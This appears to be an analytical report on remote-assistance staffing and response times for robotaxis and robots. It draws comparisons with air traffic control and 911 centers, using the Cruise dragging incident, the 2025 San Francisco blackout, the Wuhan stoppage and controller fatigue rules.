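A remote agent sometimes has to make the emergency call. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan phoned 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found that third-party callers, who phone from somewhere other than the scene, delay or prevent the recognition of cardiac arrest. The agent can give the car's exact location but may not be able to see whether a person lying beside it is breathing. If the car has a speaker and microphone, the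 agent may help most by connecting the 911 call-taker with someone at the scene.

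## What aircraft, callers and robots do while they wait

How long an operator can take to respond depends on what happens to the aircraft, caller or robot in the meantime. A robotaxi that waits a minute while an agent studies a school bus usually harms nobody. Two aircraft on crossing paths may not have that long, and a person whose heart has stopped becomes less likely to survive with every minute.

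### Aircraft keep moving

Two airliners flying toward each other, each at 480 knots, close the gap by 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 45 miles apart at the same altitude, they will break the five-mile separation rule in two and a half minutes. Before then, a controller has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and reach a pilot, and the aircraft has to turn.

People prefer far more time than they need. Rudin and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which cockpit software warned pilots of a conflict either six or ten minutes ahead. The pilots resolved every conflict with both settings and could change course in less than a minute, but they preferred ten minutes because they could spend up to four watching whether the other aircraft would give way. Earlier warnings produce more false alarms, though. Controllers in crowded parts of Europe routinely gave pilots less than five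 minutes' warning without reported accidents.

An airliner can't stop in flight, so it waits in a holding pattern, flying loops in airspace that a controller keeps clear. This removes the conflict but burns fuel, so it only postpones the controller's deadline. An aircraft with 30 minutes of spare fuel can hold for 30 minutes.

### What a minute costs a caller

Cardiac arrest has the best-known figures on delay. *LDIAED*, an engineering paper on software for automatic defibrillators, cites these survival rates:

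| Time from collapse to electric shock | Survival |
|---|---|
| Within 1 minute | Up to 90% |
| 5 minutes | About 50% |
| 7 minutes | About 30% |
| 9 to 11 minutes | About 10% |
| More than 12 minutes | 2% to 5% |

Survival after cardiac arrest falls by about ten percentage points a minute over the first seven minutes. *Quality of basic life support*, a comparison of public defibrillators, also cites a 10% rise in mortality per minute. Both figures come from older research and apply to people whose heart rhythm a shock can correct.

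A Dutch registry study, *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, measured one reason for the decline. It covered 3,723 people who had ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can stop, and whose collapse someone witnessed. When the first shock came within six minutes of the emergency call, it stopped the fibrillation in 93% of patients, but the share fell to 75% as the delay grew. Irreversible brain damage also speeds up after about four minutes without chest compressions, according to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

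Studies of ambulance response times report the loss as a change in odds instead. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites registries in Japan, Korea and Sweden in which each extra minute cut the odds of survival without serious brain damage by 10% to 15%. Odds are the number of survivors divided by the number of deaths. If 10% of patients survive, a 10% cut in the odds lowers survival to 9.1%, a drop of less than one percentage point. The same paper found that patients who waited longer for medical help were more likely to regain a heartbeat, possibly because they differed in other ways from patients who were reached sooner. Comparisons like these can't fully separate the effect of delay from the effect of such differences.

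If the chance of survival falls by ten percentage points a minute, a 15-second wait for an answer lowers it by about 2.5 points. A 911 center can't tell which waiting callers face that risk until somebody picks up, so it makes sense to apply one answering standard to every call. A robot can send its position and condition with its request, so a center can set different waiting limits for different situations.

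### The minimal risk condition

A robot's main advantage over an aircraft is that it can often stop. An automated vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition through what engineers call a minimal risk maneuver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the industry standard defines this condition as a stable, stopped one that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, it doesn't have to be the condition with the lowest risk available.

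Cruise (2024), in a filing to California's utilities commission, released two investigations of a collision involving one of its robotaxis. The technical one, by the engineering firm Exponent, lists how the company's cars responded to faults:

| Level | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor, with full driving ability | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
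| 3 | Worse driving performance | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly and stops in its lane |

The levels rank how well the car can still drive without accounting for how dangerous it is to stop there, so a car with the worst fault stops in whatever lane it is in. At levels 3 to 5, the car then waits for a field crew, and remote agents can't shorten the crew's travel time.

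Developers have told Rudin and colleagues that vehicles are at a complete stop when they ask for remote help, receive it and act on it. This is a poor plan for a truck on a highway, where a sudden stop can cause a crash. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 1,430 feet in 15 seconds. Rudin and colleagues suggest a "soft stop", in which the vehicle slows gradually while an agent works out the situation. If no answer comes within a safe period, the vehicle pulls over and asks again, so a late answer only delays it.

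### Where stopping is dangerous

| Situation | What can go wrong during the wait | A reasonable action if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a live lane | Another driver hits it or swerves around it | Move to the curb, unless it may have hit someone |
| Robot on a railroad crossing | A train arrives and can't stop | Drive clear of the track |
| Car at a fire scene | It blocks an engine or stands on a hose | Let crews at the scene direct or move it |
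| Hovering drone | The battery runs down | Fly home or land while it still has enough charge |
| Humanoid carrying a load | It drops the load or falls on someone | Put the load down, then sit or kneel |

Unlike most factory robots, a humanoid doesn't become safe when its power is cut. An industrial arm with brakes stays where it is, but a standing humanoid needs its motors to balance. Getting into a safe resting position takes several seconds and some clear floor, and the robot may need help because it lacks that time and space.

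A car that stops at a fire scene can also harm people elsewhere. If it delays an ambulance by a minute, the odds for a patient several blocks away may fall by the 10% to 15% that the registries found. Koopman warns that dozens of robotaxis waiting for help after an earthquake or a power cut could block emergency crews in the same way.

San Francisco's emergency services had complained about Cruise cars before the October 2023 collision. According to Koopman, the cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews and blocked traffic. In August 2023, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the car's passenger, and the state's motor vehicle department asked the company to scale back. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute has since led a project that produced a guide to help emergency crews deal with automated vehicles. The guide may shorten some of these encounters.

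Rudin and colleagues propose counting every case in which an emergency crew has to change its route or its work at a scene because of an automated vehicle. A count alone gives a five-second pause the same weight as a ten-minute blockage, so a company should also record the time from the crew's first signal until the vehicle is out of the way.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was driving empty on the night of 2 October 2023 when a hit-and-run driver struck the woman at an intersection and threw her into its path. Koopman combined the timelines from both investigations:

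| After the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins another stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good, after about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
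| 2 minutes | A bystander's call reaches 911 |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews are there and ask the center to keep the car still |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Cruise's first field staff arrive |

The car first stopped for a twentieth of a second. According to Exponent's report, included in Cruise's filing, it then moved because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for the car to pull into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, and an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout.

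Faster staff would not have prevented the dragging. The Arizona center connected within five seconds, well inside the 911 standard, but by then the car had been moving for up to three seconds. Staying still until someone had looked would have prevented the dragging and blocked a lane for perhaps a minute. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

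Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. He suggests that earlier criticism of cars stranded in traffic may have led Cruise to favor moving quickly. If so, the company's effort to reduce a common nuisance led to a rare but much worse injury.

Waiting helps only if the agent then makes the right decision. Koopman imagines the same car asking for permission and a remote operator telling it to pull over. The car's first video clip lasted three seconds and covered only the collision, so an agent who relied on it could have missed where the woman ended up. The live cameras offered a better chance of seeing where she was.

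The agent also has to act quickly even when the car should not move. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called 911, although the remote staff knew the car had hit a pedestrian. The company first classed the collision as minor and took two hours to raise it to major. A center therefore needs a short time limit for calling an ambulance after a collision, but no deadline for letting the car move.

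### Setting a response time for each state

A company can set these limits in three steps. It lists the states in which its robots may wait, estimates how the risk grows with time in each, and chooses how much added risk it will accept. This gives the tolerable delay, measured from the moment the robot enters the state until it leaves it. Answering the request takes up only part of that time:

Time left for answering = tolerable delay − time before the robot asks − time the agent needs to decide − time the robot needs to act

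The numbers in this example are invented. The company accepts a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm from each wait. In a city lane, each second of waiting adds a 1-in-100-million chance, so the tolerable delay is 100 seconds. The drone has ten minutes of battery left and needs eight to get home with a reserve, so it can hover for two minutes. At the railroad crossing, trains come at random, two an hour on average, and can't stop in time.

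| | Car in a city lane | Hovering drone | Robot on a railroad crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risk grows | Steadily and slowly | Hardly at all, then suddenly | Steadily and very fast |
| Tolerable delay | 100 s | 120 s | 0.002 s |
| Before it asks | 20 s | 5 s | 0 s |
| Agent decides | 30 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Robot acts | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time left for answering | 45 s | 80 s | None |
| Total delay with a 15-second answer | 70 s | 55 s | 50 s |

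A uniform 15-second rule is stricter than necessary for the car and the drone, and doesn't protect the robot on the track. The chance that a train arrives within 50 seconds is about 2.7%, and an instant answer from the agent would only reduce it to 1.9%. The robot's software has to keep it out of the crossing until there is room on the other side, and move it off the track without asking the agent. If the robot can't move, the agent's first job is to contact the railroad.

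The result for the car depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the true risk is twice as high, the tolerable delay falls to 50 seconds. The car and agent need 55 seconds even without a queue, so hiring more agents would not fix the problem. The company could gain more by making the software request help sooner, since a 20-second delay before the request is as dangerous as 20 seconds in a queue. It would also need to replace the invented risk figure with one based on its own records of near misses and time spent stopped in traffic.

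Response-time targets should reflect how the risk grows with delay, as well as how large it is. An answer that comes ten seconds late adds a little risk for the car, so a target such as answering 90% of requests within 45 seconds is reasonable. The same delay could mean a forced landing for the drone, so a target that allows one late answer in ten would be reckless. The drone should turn for home when its two minutes are up, whether or not an agent has replied.

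Separate wait limits for urgent and other requests save little staff in a large center; the bigger gain is shorter waits for urgent requests. The center with 1,660 requests an hour at 30 seconds each needs 17 agents to meet both 911 targets. If one request in 20 is urgent and the rest come from cars in city lanes, putting the urgent ones first lets 16 agents answer about 98% of the others within 45 seconds. Fewer than 1 in 4,000 urgent requests would then wait more than 15 seconds, compared with about 7% in a first-come queue with 17 agents.

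This ordering relies on the robot to report its state correctly. The Cruise car detected a collision but misclassified it, and a queue based on the car's diagnosis could have ranked a trapped pedestrian as a minor side impact. Any collision report should therefore go to the front of the queue, and the vehicle should stay still until an agent has checked around and underneath it, unless staying could be more dangerous, as on a railroad track.

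## Surges, when many need help at once

Putting urgent requests at the front of the queue shortens their wait but adds no capacity, so in a surge everyone behind them may wait for an hour or more. Air traffic control tries to prevent surges by holding aircraft on the ground. Emergency centers can't stop people from calling, so they have to answer faster or find more people to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of requests from Waymo's robotaxis, and the company stopped taking riders only after its cars had blocked an ambulance and a fire crew.

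### Holding traffic on the ground

Traffic flow management means adjusting the flow of flights to what controllers and runways can handle. The most drastic tool is a ground stop, which keeps flights bound for an airport from taking off. In a ground delay program, which is milder, the FAA gives each flight an arrival slot and works back from it to a later takeoff time. Managers can also space out the aircraft on a route. At 480 knots, aircraft 20 miles apart pass a given point at a rate of 24 an hour, so controllers in the next sector know the most they will get. Rerouting sends flights around a busy sector, though it may fill a neighboring one.

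Suppose an airport can accept 28 arrivals an hour and the airlines have scheduled 40 an hour for three hours. Thirty-six flights can't land in that time, and the last of them has to wait about 77 minutes. If it waits at the gate instead of in a holding pattern, it burns almost no fuel and needs no attention from en route controllers.

The FAA set a limit like this at Newark, New Jersey, in May 2025, after equipment failures and a shortage of controllers handling the airport's approaches. It capped the airport at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during daily runway construction, and at 34 of each at other times.

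This only works on flights that haven't left yet, and only if the forecast is accurate. It also moves traffic to a later hour, when fewer controllers may be working, as at LaGuardia on the night of the fire truck collision.

### Answering every call

San Francisco's 911 center received 3,978 calls on the day of the power cut, 43% more than its daily average of 2,785, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services. The fire department got 801 calls in 24 hours instead of the usual 507, since a power cut traps people in elevators and sets off building alarms. The city couldn't put off any of these calls until a quieter day.

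A center in this position can recall off-duty staff, but they take time to arrive. It can shorten its questions, especially for people reporting something it already knows about, but it may then miss a caller with a different emergency. It can also let some callers hang up and call them back later, which only helps if those callers can safely wait.

An overloaded dispatch center can also pass calls to another center. During the Grenfell Tower fire in London in June 2017, the fire brigade's control room had more calls than it could answer, and control rooms elsewhere in England took some of them. Staff in those rooms couldn't see the information London's control room had about the building. The brigade dropped its advice to stay inside at 2:47 a.m., nearly two hours after the first call, and everyone taking calls needed to know that. The public inquiry later recommended finding ways to give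 assisting control rooms access to the information held by the room they are helping.

### An hour of double demand

If calls arrived independently, as Erlang C assumes, a center averaging 332 calls an hour would get between 314 and 350 in about two hours out of three. It would almost never get 664, double the average. But an outage or a storm gives thousands of people a reason to call at the same moment. How often demand doubles therefore depends on how often such events happen, which can't be determined from the average call count.

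Twenty call-takers who spend 150 seconds on each call can clear 480 calls an hour. If arrivals double from 332 to 664 an hour, the backlog grows by 184 an hour. After one hour, a new caller joins a queue of 184 and waits 23 minutes. If demand then drops back to normal, the queue shrinks by only 148 calls an hour and takes another 75 minutes to clear.

If demand stays at 664 an hour, the center's options differ a lot in how quickly they clear those 184 callers:

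| Measure after the first hour | New calls per hour | Calls cleared per hour | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 664 | 480 | Never; it keeps growing |
| Eight more call-takers | 664 | 672 | 23 hours |
| Another center takes a third of new calls | 443 | 480 | 5 hours |
| Calls cut to 100 seconds | 664 | 720 | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| Eight more people and shorter calls | 664 | 1,008 | 32 minutes |

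Adding eight people, a 40% increase, once a queue has formed does little more than stop it from growing. Adding them at the start of the surge would have prevented nearly all of the queue. This is the main argument for the air traffic approach, where managers act on a forecast instead of on the queue.

In practice, callers also give up. If they hang up after five minutes on average, the queue levels off at about 15 people, but 184 callers an hour go without help. Robotaxis can wait longer than that, and they block the road while they wait.

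### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they occasionally ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that after asking, a car stays put until an agent answers.

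This timeline combines that filing with the city's:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals are already dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number |
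| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a working fire; ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its rides |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city gets more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about the car near the fire. He kept sending locations to her for another three hours.

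Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, totaling at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Its summary of a March hearing also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams and that some had nothing to do with dark signals. The commission's definition is meant to cover only cars that can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it can't always identify those cases without an expert reviewing each stop.

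The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, once for 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low because staff were busy with the emergency and didn't write everything down.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo blames the backlog on a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, but its own figures don't fully explain it. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed an agent for 30 seconds, and all of them had happened within one hour, the load would have been about 58 erlangs, enough to keep 58 agents busy for the whole hour. Two months later, Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time. The cars actually requested confirmation at only some signals, and over a longer period.

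There are several possible explanations. The agents also serve other cities, and only some may have been certified for this type of request. The sun had set just before 5 p.m., and a dark intersection full of confused drivers takes longer to judge than a double-parked van. A car that couldn't move after getting its answer may have sent another request. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the cellular network was also down, which neither of Waymo's accounts mentions. More agents would help with a staff shortage but not with a car that has no signal. Outsiders can't tell what caused the problem without the request counts and answering times.

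Some cars were also stuck behind each other. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes six Waymo cars blocking an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free certain cars first, which is hard when the remote assistance system treats each car separately. Robots blocked in a warehouse aisle have the same problem.

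Waymo's hotline for emergency crews failed as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. In the total time, dispatchers could have answered about 62 emergency calls at 150 seconds each.

Yet 31 calls in five hours is a small load. Even counting all the hold time as work, it averages about half a call in progress at a time (0.5 erlangs). If dispatchers had been the only callers, three people with no other duties would have answered about 98% of these calls immediately. Police officers and firefighters were probably calling too, so Waymo may have needed more than three people, but hardly dozens. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers placed five calls to the same line, totaling 38 minutes, without an effective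 response.

### Waymo's changes

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so they ask agents about dark signals less often. Koopman says that the more conservative the logic for requesting help, the larger the staffing surge a company has to be ready for. But these requests were a safety check, and the cars now make fewer of them when intersections are most disorderly. The added risk depends on how often agents used to tell a car to wait, and Waymo's filing doesn't include that number.

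Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. Such an alert can detect a surge within minutes. At 332 requests an hour, an average five-minute period brings 28. If the normal rate were constant, an alert set at 50 requests in five minutes would go off by chance about once every 40 days. If requests doubled, it would go off in the first five minutes about 78% of the time, when the backlog in the earlier example would be only about 15. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after requests began to surge. By then, the same backlog would have reached about 170.

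At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company had given its hotline staff more training and set up a kind of triage for operational problems. They declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when the company would have more capacity, SFCTA reports. Waymo also says it has strengthened its surge staffing, again without giving numbers, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). In the example, having eight extra hires ready within ten minutes would be very different from calling them at home an hour into the surge.

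### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan. Police began getting reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Singh, citing Reuters, reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that at least 100 of the more than 1,000 cars in the city stopped. Police recorded no injuries.

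Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage by early September, after cars had returned to some suburban districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Press accounts of the cause differ. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their safety rules required. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, a Vietnamese report, cites a source who claims that Baidu's engineers told the cars to stop so that they could collect data, and puts the number of stopped cars at about 200.

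If the cars did lose their connection, the remote assistance queue may have looked short while the roads filled up. FintecDaily quotes a passenger who saw a message promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, and someone answered in well under 20 seconds. That response time is close to the 911 standard, but the agent could only offer a refund and let the passenger get out. 凤凰网科技 reports that another passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police arrived.

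Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars after the failure, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Straits Times). A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to choose a reasonable course of action locally when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This requirement is right for surges too, because a car at an intersection gets no help whether the connection is dead or the remote agent is too busy to answer.

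Waymo has had smaller stoppages since the blackout. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes holiday traffic that trapped around a dozen cars, some of which ran out of battery and needed a tow. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there during heavy rain in November. The pause was probably sensible, but it again came after the problem had started, when several cars had already blocked flooded intersections.

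### Parking the fleet in time

A robotaxi company has more control over its demand than the FAA has over airlines. It can refuse rides, keep cars out of a district, or order the whole fleet to park. The hypothetical 1,000-car fleet from the staffing example normally sends about 332 requests an hour. If an outage doubles the rate per car, 20 agents can keep up only if the company removes 28% of the cars from the road. To get back to normal answering times, it has to remove half of them.

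Getting robotaxis off the road creates work too. Cars heading for the depot have to cross the same dark intersections and may ask for help at each one. Those with passengers have to finish the ride or find somewhere safe to let people out. The depot may have lost power, as some of Waymo's buildings did. Unlike a plane delayed at its gate, a robotaxi also has to find somewhere to park. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which avoided sending them all through the same streets together. Even so, the city's reports of stopped cars peaked after the suspension.

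A company therefore has to act on signs that appear before its own queue grows. In San Francisco, it could have reacted to the first dark traffic signals around noon, the substation fire at 2:18 p.m., or the loss of power at its own buildings by 3 p.m. Suspending all rides at 3 p.m. would have been hard to defend at the time, because the cars were still coping. A less disruptive step would have been to stop sending more cars into the blackout area, much as flow managers space out air traffic before ordering a ground stop. "California loses power all the time," Cummings, now at George Mason University, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), rejecting the idea that such events are too rare to plan for.

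Identical software makes the surge worse because every car applies the same rule when it is uncertain. If the rule is to stop and call the center, a thousand cars at dark traffic signals will all do so at once. Human drivers would each decide for themselves how to proceed, and some would drive badly, but they wouldn't all call the same office. Identical software also makes the problem easier to fix, since the company can change the rule for every car in an afternoon if the cars still have a connection. For when they don't, the cars need instructions stored on board, such as to park at the nearest safe spot if they can't reach the center for a few minutes.

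Cars that can't move themselves need a person to come to them. Cummings estimates that resolving a robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes on average, according to GSMinfo. At that rate, ten field crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars, even with no traffic jams and no travel time between cars. Police officers and firefighters often get there sooner, but they have the least time to spare during a blackout. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make companies test them in joint exercises with the city. A useful exercise would cut off both the cars' network and the depot's power, then count how many vehicles are still in the road after an hour.

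## Time limits, rest and handover

In the example where demand doubled for an hour, the 20 call-takers needed two hours and 15 minutes to work through the surge and its backlog. A US air traffic controller would usually have had a break by then. Aviation authorities limit how long a shift lasts and how soon the next one starts, and most controllers also have an agreed limit on how long they work without a break. Emergency dispatchers have few comparable limits, and governments have written hardly any for people who assist robots.

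### Regulation, order and agreement

US controllers' limits come from a federal regulation, an FAA order, and an agreement between the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA. The regulation, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), has the force of law but applies to tower controllers and sets fairly loose limits. The FAA's order to its own facilities sets stricter limits in *Watch Supervision-Terminal/En Route*, but the agency can amend or suspend them with a notice.

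| Limit | Regulation | FAA order | Union agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without a break | None | None; breaks of "reasonable duration" | Two hours, normally |
| Work in one shift | 10 hours | 10 hours controlling traffic | |
| Rest between shifts | 8 hours, if work would exceed 10 hours in 24 | 10 hours | |
| Rest around a midnight shift | No special rule | 12 hours before and after; the FAA has suspended the 12 hours before for 2026 | Longer breaks during the shift, if staffing allows |
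| Shifts in a row | No special rule | Six without a regular day off | |
| Weekly rest | 24 hours in a row | 30 hours in a row | |

The best-known limit, two hours, is also the least binding. FAA and NATCA (2016) agreed that controllers "should not be required" to work longer than that without a break away from the operations room. If controllers at a facility routinely work longer, a union official and an FAA director must meet and make a plan. Controllers have no duties during a break, but a supervisor can call them back. A controller who doesn't get an uninterrupted 30-minute meal break between the fourth and sixth hours receives extra pay worth a quarter of the hourly rate, so a short-staffed facility can withhold the meal break at little cost.

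Midnight shifts have extra rules. The order limits ten-hour midnight shifts to four in any six days and doesn't allow a day shift immediately before one. Managers must assign at least two fully certified people to a midnight shift unless they have nobody available. When one controller works an area alone between midnight and 5 a.m., neighboring facilities normally have to get a spoken or keyed acknowledgment from that controller before handing over an aircraft. If the controller doesn't answer, they must find out why at once. In March 2011, the only person in the Washington National tower, a supervisor on his fourth overnight shift in a row, fell asleep, and two airliners landed without help from the tower. A robot operations center with one person on duty at night could use the same check, with software that alerts someone elsewhere if the operator doesn't acknowledge a request.

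### The changes after the 2024 fatigue panel

Many controllers work a weekly pattern called the 2-2-1, or "rattler". In an example from the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a controller starts at 1:30 p.m. on two days and at 7 a.m. on the next two, then returns at 11 p.m. on the fourth day for a midnight shift. The pattern fits five shifts into less than five days and leaves more than 80 hours off, which many controllers like. But each change moves the working day earlier, and before the midnight shift the controller can sleep only during the day.

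In December 2023, after press reports of exhausted controllers and a run of close calls, the head of the FAA asked three fatigue experts to review controllers' schedules. In their April 2024 report, they recommended a plan to end the 2-2-1 schedule. At the time, the FAA required eight hours between shifts, or nine before a day shift. The FAA (2024) responded by ordering ten hours between shifts and twelve before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days. Two weeks later, the FAA (2024) told staff that it was delaying the change while it talked to the union.

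The FAA and NATCA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in July 2024, kept the ten-hour rest between shifts, required twelve hours off before and after a midnight shift, and applied to the 2025 schedules. It also barred managers from assigning controllers overtime on their days off more than two weeks in a row, unless a controller volunteered for a third. The FAA promised to reduce traffic to match staffing if the new rest periods left a shift short of controllers.

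The rule requiring air traffic controllers to have twelve hours off before a midnight shift lasted one year. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended it for all of 2026, though controllers must still have twelve hours off afterwards. According to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*, the stated aim was more flexibility to staff busy evenings.

Under the order, an eight-hour day shift before a midnight shift can't start earlier than 5:30 a.m. With the twelve-hour rule suspended, a controller can work from 5:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m., return at 11:30 p.m. and finish at 7:30 a.m., which makes 16 hours of work in 26. Under the rule, the second shift could not have started until 1:30 a.m. To fit the twelve-hour rule, the 2025 schedules allowed a six-hour shift before the midnight shift, so a controller could leave at 11:30 a.m. and return twelve hours later.

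The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), in effect since 6 August, makes it easier for controllers to nap during breaks. It directs supervisors to prevent sleep only in the rooms where people control traffic, so a controller can nap elsewhere. The FAA and the union agreed in 2024 to develop a minimum length for these breaks, but the notice doesn't set one. The length matters because people are groggy for a while after waking, and a supervisor may call a napping controller back to work.

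### How Britain sets the limits

British controllers long worked under a national scheme called SRATCOH, which regulated both shifts and breaks. A controller could work for at most two hours before a break of at least 30 minutes, though quiet units could get longer periods approved. Shifts lasted no more than ten hours, with at least twelve hours between them in most cases. After two night shifts in a row, the controller had 54 hours off. The usual twelve-hour gap would rule out the change from a day shift to a midnight shift that the FAA allows in 2026.

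Since 2020, European Union law has instead required each air traffic provider to consult its controllers and then set its own maximum for hours, consecutive days and time without a break, and its own minimum for rest. This flexibility suits a continent where some towers handle a few flights a day and others more than a thousand. However, a provider short of staff could set limits that let its controllers get too tired, and only a regulator that examines the provider's reasoning can prevent this. A government that asked robot companies to write their own limits would face the same problem.

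### How much controllers sleep

Controllers reported sleeping an average of 6.5 hours before a day shift and 2.3 hours before a midnight shift, according to an NTSB letter cited by the AASM, an association of sleep doctors. The NTSB had taken up the subject after a crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, when a regional jet took off from the wrong runway and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. The controller was alone in the tower. He had finished a day shift at 2:30 p.m., slept for about two hours, and returned at 11:30 p.m. He cleared the jet for takeoff, then turned away to do paperwork. The NTSB blamed the pilots. It concluded that the controller was probably tired, but it couldn't determine how much that affected him, because he didn't always watch takeoffs even when rested.

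For NASA's *Controller Fatigue Assessment Report*, controllers kept sleep logs, took alertness tests several times a shift, and wore wrist devices that recorded their sleep. Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015) reports that 76% of the controllers in the field study worked schedules that led to chronic fatigue. Even eight to ten hours of recovery sleep might not restore their full alertness.

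A National Academies committee was "astonished" in 2014 that the rules still allowed the 2-2-1 schedule, PBS reported. The main argument for the schedule was that FAA research had found others tiring too. But the 2024 panel pointed out that the research had compared the 2-2-1 only with schedules then in use, none of which followed the best advice on sleep.

There is much less evidence that tired controllers cause more accidents. The National Academies consider the effect of staffing levels on fatigue and safety unproven, partly because the FAA hasn't given outside researchers the data they need. Radar centers recorded 1,026 losses of separation in fiscal 2023, 16% fewer than the average for 2017 to 2019, although overtime had risen. That count includes pilot errors and doesn't cover towers, so it is poor evidence that the schedules are safe. The case for rest rules depends mainly on decades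 of research into how lack of sleep affects people in general.

### 167 hours of overtime

The National Academies calculated that annual overtime per full-time controller rose by 126 hours, or 308%, between 2010 and 2024. That implies a rise from about 41 hours to 167, and the 2024 total equals roughly 21 eight-hour shifts. Overtime grew from 2% of all hours worked to 9%. FAA officials regard anything above 2% as a possible sign of understaffing.

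Controllers' hours vary widely around the average. In the first nine months of fiscal 2024, 6% of two-week time sheets showed 96 hours or more, the equivalent of six eight-hour days each week. At nine facilities, the share was over 20%.

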